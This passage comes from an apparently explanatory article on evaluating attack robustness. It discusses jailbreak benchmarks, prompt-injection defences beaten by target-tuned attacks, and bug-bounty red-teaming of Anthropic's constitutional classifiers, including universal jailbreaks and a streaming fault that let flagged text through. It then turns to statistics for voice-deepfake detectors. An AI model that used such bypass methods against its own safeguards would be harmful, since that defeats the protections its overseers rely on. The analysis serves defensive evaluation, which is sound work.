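Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most room to increase unsafe responses on hazards that chatbots usually refuse. That is plausible, though the baseline figures come from small samples. Each hazard has 192 plain responses, so the 1.56% unsafe rate for violent crimes represents three responses.

Results varied widely between attacks and between systems. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a fixed structure did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories had rates of 12% to 15%, barely above the rate without any attack. Attackers who know which methods work would choose those, so the 18.65% average understates the danger they pose.

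The three smaller systems had an average gap of about 21 points. If the overall average weights every system equally, these three account for the whole 7.57-point rise, and the five larger systems had an average gap of about zero. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but that version used different systems, prompts, attacks and judges, so the drop to 7.57 isn't evidence that chatbots have become safer.

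### Negative gaps and unreliable judges

Three of the larger systems, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning the judges found fewer unsafe responses with attacks than without. Some of this could be chance. Each system gave 264 plain responses, and a rate of 11% on that many has a margin of error of about 4 points.

A chatbot might also misunderstand a disguised request and reply with something harmless, in which case a more capable successor that understood the request could do worse. Or it might recognise the disguise and refuse the request regardless of its content. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right, and they also suspect that the judges may be making errors. Testing harmless requests in the same disguises would help distinguish the explanations, because a chatbot that refused those too would be reacting to the disguise. The benchmark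 has no such prompts, so a system can improve its result by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

The judges are a bigger problem. Maple and colleagues checked them against 859 human-labelled responses. Nine people labelled the first 40 and largely agreed on which were unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88. One person labelled the rest. The judges marked 16.4% of unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe. The designers deliberately favoured the second error because missing a dangerous response seemed worse.

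These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. The unsafe-response rate that judges report is

reported rate = (1 − share of unsafe responses missed) × true rate + share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)

With the published error rates, the expected reported rate would be 37.9% even if every response were safe, and higher if any were unsafe. The reported rate was only 18.65% overall and 35.7% for the most effective category of attack. The judges must therefore have flagged safe responses as unsafe far less often in the benchmark than on the human-labelled set, perhaps because the benchmark had more plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This means the published error rates cannot be used to correct the benchmark results.

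The reported Resilience Gap of 7.57 points might be too low or too high. If the judges missed unsafe responses and wrongly flagged safe ones at the same rates with and without attacks, the true gap would be larger. But Maple and colleagues say that responses to disguised prompts are harder to judge. If the judges missed 16.4% of unsafe responses in both conditions, but wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses to plain prompts and 12% of safe responses to disguised ones, the reported rate of unsafe responses would rise by about 6.5 points even if the attacks had no effect. The rates under attack are also similar for every hazard, between 14.8% and 22.7%, which could happen if many of the flags were mistakes unrelated to the hazard.

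MLCommons grades each system relative to a reference system, partly to cancel out errors that affect all systems, but this works only partially. If the reference system actually responds unsafely 2% of the time and another system does so 10% of the time, the second system's rate is five times as high, which should earn it the lowest grade, "Poor". If the judges also wrongly flag 10% of safe responses, the reported rates become 11.8% and 19%. The ratio falls to 1.6, and the second system gets a "Fair".

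Even with perfect judges, the results would give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve, as with surrogate-tuned speech. Each attack used a known technique in a single message, and Maple and colleagues used the same settings against every system instead of tuning them to each target.

### Fixed attacks and target-tuned attacks

A study by He and colleagues measured how much attacks on prompt-injection defences gain from being tuned to their target. It used 420 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks. The researchers used five kinds of fixed attack, which were the same for every defence, and six tuning methods, which repeatedly revised the hidden instructions based on how the defended agent behaved. Tuning was expensive, so they ran it on only 40 cases.

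The table shows how often an agent built on the language model Qwen3-4B carried out the attacker's task. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that screen what the agent reads. MELON compares the agent's behaviour in two runs, MetaSecAlign trains the agent itself, and RETA is the researchers' own method.

| Defence | Worst fixed attack, 420 cases | Worst tuned attack, 40 cases | Average of six tuned attacks |
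|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% | 2.9% |

PIGuard's failure rates of 5.7% under fixed attacks and 50% under tuned attacks cover different cases. The 5.7% is 24 failures in 420 cases under its worst fixed attack. The 50% is 20 failures in 40 cases, which the researchers picked because a simple fixed attack had already worked on the undefended agent. All 24 of the fixed-attack failures could in principle be among those 40 cases, which would give a failure rate of 60% without any tuning. This is unlikely, but only running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the rise comes from tuning. The 50% is also the worst result from six attacks, so it includes some luck, and its 95% interval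 is roughly 35% to 65%.

A fairer comparison is between agents with and without a defence on the same cases. Against the worst fixed attack, PIGuard cut the failure rate from 46.2% to 5.7%. Against tuned attacks, the average failure rate was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% without it, so the classifier gave no measurable protection. On a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the worst tuned attack succeeded 35% of the time with or without PIGuard, although PIGuard had held the worst fixed attack to 3.1%. This is good evidence that fixed attacks had overstated PIGuard's value, even if the size of the jump in the table is unreliable.

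Other defences kept more of their benefit against tuned attacks. MetaSecAlign still cut the average success rate of these attacks from 32.1% to 12.5%. RETA did best, but its inventors ran the comparison, and its worst result, 7.5%, was three failures in 40.

The tuned attacks also assumed a well-informed attacker. Four of the six methods allowed between 80 and 260 attempts per case, and the search-based method that was most effective against most defences used the agent's full record of messages and tool use. Someone who plants instructions on a web page would rarely have access to that record unless they could run the same agent themselves.

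Blocking attacks also made the agent less likely to finish the user's own task. Under fixed attacks, it finished the task 44.5% of the time without a defence, 33.8% with PIGuard and 25.5% with PromptGuard. Neither classifier lowered the completion rate when there was no attack, so a test using only clean inputs would not have shown this drop.

### What human testers add

Automated tuning is limited to methods that researchers have already programmed. People can invent new approaches, and they adjust their attacks as they go when they can see a system's responses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) combined human testers with three kinds of automated search and, according to Fomin, bypassed twelve recent defences.

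*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. They held 271,588 chats and submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate was 13% per submission but 3% per chat, because participants could try several times before submitting. Neither rate predicts how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, since participants could choose their targets and reuse ideas that had worked.

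In a harder test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a chatbot protected by an early version of their classifiers. They offered up to $15,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

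That version also refused many harmless requests. The later version, which had the 0.38-point rise in refusals, was tested against automated attacks instead. It refused over 95% of held-out jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. The result from human testers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems, and a buyer would want both from the same system.

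A fault in the surrounding software made one report from the human test briefly look like a universal jailbreak. The software kept sending text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed this.

Further testing of the older design revealed two new classes of attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's response, a new classifier that judges the chatbot's output together with the user's request. The paper counts serious vulnerabilities per query because the systems had received different amounts of testing. A vulnerability was serious if one method got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older design (about 19 per million) and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one (about 9 per million).

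The halved rate is weaker evidence than the number of queries suggests. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, the new one would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Counting queries also gives each one equal weight, although a skilled tester may learn far more per query than a beginner.

An attack that gets past a classifier may still not get the attacker a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to a set of hard science questions, and the chatbot's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Human tests that grade the detail of the answers account for some of this loss, but a count of prompts that pass the filter does not.

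The final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in 1,700 hours of testing. The paid testers had also failed against an earlier version, since none of their methods got answers to all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Experts outside the bounty programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools, so the paid testers had failed partly because of limits in their own skill, time and equipment.

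## Turning test scores into a robustness estimate

A held-out test gives a separate error rate for each attack, and these rates can vary widely. AASIST's EERs on the ASVspoof 5 evaluation attacks, for example, ranged from about 9% to 60%. A bank that wants to know how often fraudsters will beat its countermeasure has to combine these rates and work out how uncertain the result is. It also has to check that the test used a threshold the bank could have chosen in practice.

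### Pooled, average and worst-attack error

Suppose a countermeasure runs at a fixed threshold and accepts 2% of 9,000 fakes from one synthesiser and 50% of 1,000 fakes from another. The overall error rate could be 6.8% if we pool all the fakes, 26% if we average the two synthesisers' rates, or 50% if we take the higher rate.

| Summary | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | (180 + 500) / 10,000 = 6.8% | How often will fraudsters succeed if they use the two synthesisers in the same 9-to-1 ratio as the test? |
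| Average | (2% + 50%) / 2 = 26% | How often will a fraudster succeed who picks one of the two at random? |
| Worst attack | 50% | How often will a fraudster succeed who knows which one works better? |

The pooled rate is the hardest to defend, because the mix of recordings in a test usually reflects how the testers collected them more than what fraudsters use. The average doesn't depend on that mix, but it still assumes that attackers don't learn from experience.

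The international standard for testing presentation attacks, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines a headline error rate as the error rate for the most successful kind of attack within a given level of attacker skill and resources. It gives an example with ten kinds of attack, each tried 100 times. One system stops every attempt with nine kinds and none with the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another stops 85% of attempts with each kind. The first system has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind of attack can get in every time. That system would be the better choice only if something else kept attackers from using the tenth kind.

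The worst-attack rate can rise but not fall as testers add attacks, so the same detector will tend to look worse in a more thorough test. A buyer can't fairly compare worst-attack rates from tests with very different numbers of attacks.

EERs are harder to combine than error rates at a fixed threshold, because changing the mix of recordings also moves the threshold. In an example from *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (Kwok, Yip and colleagues, 2025), the threshold was −3.78 with one subset of the test data, 1.95 with another subset in its place, and −3.67 with both, so the second subset barely affected the combined threshold.

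They therefore calculated a separate EER for each of 164 synthesisers and reported both the average and the maximum. For three detectors built on wav2vec 2.0, the average EER was between 8% and 11%, while the maximum was between 64% and 87%. A buyer who saw only the averages would not know that these detectors misclassify most of the speech from some synthesisers. However, each EER has its own threshold, and a bank has to use one threshold for all attacks, so neither figure is an error rate the bank would see in practice.

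Those figures are also averages over nine collections of genuine speech, and results varied widely between collections. One detector had an average EER of 1% when the genuine recordings were read news sentences and 22% when they were celebrity interviews. Kwok and colleagues advise against merging these results into one number, since an operator needs the result for the kind of speech it handles.

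### Attacks, not recordings, determine the uncertainty

AASIST's pooled EER on the evaluation set was 29.12%. A common formula for the 95% margin of error, used for example in *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification with Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), is

margin = 1.96 × ½ × √(EER × (1 − EER) × (1/G + 1/F))

where G is the number of genuine recordings and F the number of fakes. With 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes, the margin is 0.13 percentage points. This would make AASIST's error rate one of the most precisely known quantities in the field.

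The formula assumes that every recording is an independent draw, but the fakes come from only sixteen attacks, and a detector that misses one recording from an attack is likely to miss others. The alternative is to treat each attack as one observation. Wang and colleagues report sixteen EERs for AASIST, with a mean of 28.2% and a standard deviation of 13.8 points. The calculation is then:

1. The standard error of the mean is 13.8 / √16, or about 3.5 points.
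2. With sixteen observations, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.13 (from the t distribution, which allows for the small sample).
3. The margin is 2.13 × 3.5, or about 7.4 points, which gives an interval of 21% to 36%.

This margin is more than 50 times as wide as the first one. The 542,086 fakes are about as informative about attacks in general as 170 fakes would be if each came from a different, independently chosen attack. Another million recordings from the same sixteen attacks would barely narrow the margin.

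Statisticians call such groups of related observations *clusters*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage of text. If answers within a cluster are unrelated, the method gives the ordinary margin of error. The margin widens as the answers become more correlated, until at perfect correlation each cluster counts as a single observation. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot filter tested on thousands of prompts from a dozen jailbreak techniques.

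Both margins can be useful, for different purposes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a system's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from its accuracy on the wider population of similar items. The narrow margin applies only to these sixteen attacks, and even for these 0.13 points is too small, because the evaluation set has only 737 speakers and many of its recordings are encoded copies of others. The wide margin applies to attacks in general, which is what a bank cares about.

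*TwinShift* (2025) supports treating the attack as the main unit. It tested detectors on familiar and unfamiliar synthesisers and speakers, changing them separately and together. The average EER was about 1.0% when both were familiar, 5.2% with new speakers, 39.6% with a new synthesiser and 54.8% with both new. Speakers therefore matter too, especially once the synthesiser has changed, but a test with thousands of speakers and three synthesisers would put effort into speakers that should go into synthesisers.

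### Why the wide interval is still too narrow

Several of the sixteen attacks also share a base system, so the sixteen results are not independent observations. Averaging the EERs within each family of related attacks leaves nine values and widens the interval to 17–40%.

The next attack may be much easier or harder than average, so an interval for a single new attack has to be wider than an interval for the average and include the full spread between attacks.

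| What the interval describes | Independent observations | 95% interval for AASIST's EER |
|---|---|---|
| The pooled EER, with every recording independent | 680,774 recordings | 29.0% to 29.3% |
| The average attack | 16 attacks | 21% to 36% |
| The average attack family | 9 families | 17% to 40% |
| One new attack | 16 attacks | about 0% to 59% |

The last row means that AASIST might stop nearly all of a new attack or might do worse than chance, which is a fair summary of the evidence. The figures are rough because the formulas assume that error rates follow a bell curve, and nine or sixteen observations are too few to check that assumption. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals based on this approximation can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points or with clustered data.

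A bigger problem is that the organisers chose these attacks rather than drawing them at random from those that fraudsters will use. Seven of the sixteen have adversarial filters. If fraudsters mostly use commercial cloning services, the true average could lie well outside the interval in either direction. ISO/IEC makes the same point about fake fingerprints. Testers could define tens of thousands of kinds from current materials, and even after hundreds of thousands of trials the error rates would not apply to the next set of new materials. No formula can correct for this, so testers can only choose attacks that resemble what the operator expects to face and report how they chose them.

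Comparisons between detectors are more certain than estimates of either detector's error rate, because both detectors face the same attacks. RawNet2's average EER over the sixteen attacks was 35.5%, with an interval of 29% to 42%, which overlaps AASIST's. But RawNet2 did worse on fourteen of the sixteen attacks, and its EER was 7.3 points higher on average across all sixteen, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 9.5 points. This is quite strong evidence that AASIST is better on attacks like these, although its actual error rate is very uncertain.

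Testers who have the individual verdicts can also estimate uncertainty by resampling. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies biometric login products, requires this for ordinary recognition errors in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). A laboratory draws people at random from its test group, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, then draws login attempts for each person and recalculates the error rate. After at least 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the rate depends on who was in the group. A spoofing test could resample attack families first and then recordings within each family, though with only nine families the interval would tend to be too narrow.

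### When no attack gets through

If a detector stops every attack in a test, its measured error rate and standard deviation are both zero. The usual formula then gives a margin of error of zero, which is wrong, so statisticians use the *rule of three* instead. NIST (2015) lists papers on it from as early as 1981.

Suppose a chatbot filter lets through a share p of attacks in the long run. The chance that it blocks all of N independent attacks is (1 − p)^N. The largest p that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time satisfies

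(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N

If the filter blocks 300 out of 300 jailbreaks, the tester can be 95% confident that its long-run failure rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attacks without a failure.

The 3 in the rule depends on the confidence level. The FIDO Alliance accepts 80% confidence for its pass mark, which lowers the 3 to 1.61. It applies the rule to tests of whether a system confuses two people. With 25 people there are 300 possible pairs, so a system that never confuses any of them has an upper limit on its error rate of 1.61/300, or 0.54%. But each person appears in 24 of those pairs, and someone with an unusually common face could cause several errors, so the pairs are not fully independent and the limit is somewhat too low.

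Samples in attack tests are usually much less independent. Suppose the 300 jailbreaks are 100 rewordings of each of three templates. The tester can claim that the filter blocks at least 97% of rewordings of each template, since the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/100, or 3%. But the test includes only three templates, so the upper limit on the failure rate across templates in general is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. The filter could fail to stop more than half of all templates and still have a fair chance of stopping the three in the test. Sixteen independent templates without a failure would lower the limit to 17%, and 299 would lower it to 1%.

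The rule also assumes that attackers draw from the same pool of attacks as the tester. An attacker who searches for failures and reuses them breaks that assumption. Suppose the filter lets through one in 1,000 random rewordings of a jailbreak. A test of 300 would probably find no failures, but an attacker who tries 5,000 has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse that prompt and get through every time, even though the filter's failure rate on random rewordings is still 0.1%.

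An attacker who gets useful feedback from each attempt would need far fewer attempts. ISO/IEC notes that different testers may get higher or lower error rates with the same kind of attack, depending on their experience, knowledge and resources. A report of zero failures must therefore describe how hard the testers tried. Even then, a better attacker could still succeed, because any such search is limited.

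### Fixing the threshold in advance

A robustness estimate should use a threshold set before the test, but the EER and the minDCF depend on thresholds chosen in hindsight. The *actual detection cost*, or actDCF, uses the same formula as the minDCF with a threshold set in advance from the costs alone.

The threshold comes from comparing two expected costs. Accepting a recording X is costly if it is fake, and rejecting it is costly if it is genuine. With the costs and frequencies that make up the weight β, accepting is the cheaper choice when

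p(X | genuine) / p(X | spoofed) > 1/β

In logarithmic form, the rule is that the detector should accept X when its score is above −ln β. For ASVspoof 5, β is 1.9 and the threshold is −0.64. The threshold is negative because the challenge's weights penalise rejecting genuine speech more heavily overall than accepting a fake, so the detector should accept a recording even when the evidence points slightly towards a fake.

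This works only if the scores are *calibrated*, that is, if each score is the logarithm of that ratio. A calibrated score of 2.3 means recordings with that score are ten times as common among genuine speech as among fakes, since ln 10 is about 2.3. A detector can rank recordings almost perfectly and still be badly calibrated, as Wang and colleagues found with the winner of the open condition.

| Entry | EER | minDCF | actDCF |
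|---|---|---|---|
| T45 (first place) | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T27 (third place) | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

T45, the best detector in the challenge, gave every recording a score between 0 and 1, so all of them scored above the textbook threshold of −0.64. At that threshold, T45 rejected no genuine recordings and accepted every fake, which gives a cost of 1.9 × 0 + 1 = 1.

Other entries had the same problem as T45. By my count of the published results, 14 of the 34 open-condition entries had an actDCF of exactly 1.000, including four of the top eleven.

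If the organisers had ranked entries by actDCF, T27 would have come first and T13, which placed sixth, would have come second. The teams had little reason to calibrate their scores, because the challenge encouraged calibration but ranked entries by minDCF. Wang and colleagues say that future editions may make calibration part of the main ranking.

The fault is also easy to repair. T45's scores look like probabilities that a recording is genuine, and a standard formula, the *logit*, turns a probability y into a log ratio:

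new score = ln(y / (1 − y))

A raw score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.1 becomes −2.2. The threshold of −0.64 now corresponds to a raw score of about 0.34, so the detector can reject recordings again. The order of the recordings stays the same, so the EER and the minDCF don't change. Wang and colleagues report that this step greatly reduced T45's costs over a range of thresholds and brought them closer to those of a perfectly calibrated version.

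The logit suits only scores that behave like probabilities. T27's team used logistic regression, a more general method that multiplies each score by one constant and adds another, with both constants chosen to fit labelled recordings. Those recordings must come from development data, because constants fitted to the test labels would again give a result chosen in hindsight. New attacks can still make the calibration inaccurate, and T27's actDCF was nearly 50% higher than its minDCF. Reporting both shows how much of the error better calibration could remove and how much would require a better detector.

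A bank can also set its threshold without calibrated scores, by running the detector on recent genuine calls and choosing the threshold that rejects, say, 2% of them. This requires no fake calls, and the bank has plenty of genuine ones. The test then measures how many attacks get through at that threshold.

### A model report

The following report describes a fictional countermeasure at a bank. The testers held out eight attack families and made 250 fakes with each, every fake imitating a different customer.

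| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A fraudster with publicly available cloning software and up to 30 seconds of the victim's speech |
| Access | None to the detector, its scores or its training data; one attempt per account |
| Attack families | Eight, all absent from development; chosen from tools seen in recent fraud cases, plus one older method |
| Threshold | Set before the test to reject 2% of genuine calls from the previous month |
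| Genuine calls rejected | 48 of 2,000, one call per customer: 2.4% (95% interval 1.7% to 3.1%) |
| Average attack acceptance rate | 10% (95% interval 1% to 19%, with families as the unit) |
| Worst family | 34% (95% interval 28% to 40%, for that family only) |
| Detection cost, with β = 1.9 | 0.146 at the fixed threshold; 0.131 at the best threshold in hindsight |
| Test date | December 2026 |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the detector, threshold or phone system changes |

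The report also gives the result for each family:

| Attack family | Fakes accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloning service A | 0 of 250 | 0% (upper limit 1.2%) |
| Commercial cloning service B | 10 of 250 | 4% |
| Open-source synthesiser C | 10 of 250 | 4% |
| Open-source synthesiser D | 15 of 250 | 6% |
| Voice conversion E | 20 of 250 | 8% |
| Voice conversion F | 25 of 250 | 10% |
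| Neural-codec synthesiser G | 35 of 250 | 14% |
| Joined snippets of real speech | 85 of 250 | 34% |

Because each family has the same number of fakes, the pooled rate is also 10%. If the testers had treated all 2,000 fakes as independent, they would have reported an interval of 8.7% to 11.3%. The bank might then have planned its fraud losses around a figure that one new cloning tool could make wrong. By the same rough method as for AASIST, a ninth family could have an acceptance rate from 0% to 37%.

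The bank can use different lines for different decisions. To forecast losses from fraudsters who don't know which tool works, it can reasonably start with the average, but should switch to a weighted average if it knows which tools they use. To decide whether a voice login is safe enough to authorise large transfers, it should use the 34%.

These figures don't cover attackers who tune their attacks. If the testers also tune voice conversion F on two public detectors and 120 of 250 new fakes get through, they should report that 48% separately and describe the access and effort the attack required. Averaging it with the other eight rates would produce a number that doesn't describe any particular fraudster.

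Few published results have an expiry date, but there is a good case for adding one. Kwok and colleagues tested three detectors trained mainly on 2019 data. All three did well on collections of fakes from 2022 or earlier, but much worse on most collections from 2024. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) sorts detectors' errors by the year each synthesiser appeared, and a bank could do the same to see how quickly its own countermeasure is losing accuracy.

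Nobody has established how long a robustness estimate stays valid, so the six-month validity period in the model report is a judgement. The bank can check that judgement by testing a few newly released synthesisers each month at the same threshold. If one gets past the detector clearly more often than the worst known family, which does so 34% of the time, the bank should withdraw the report without waiting for June.
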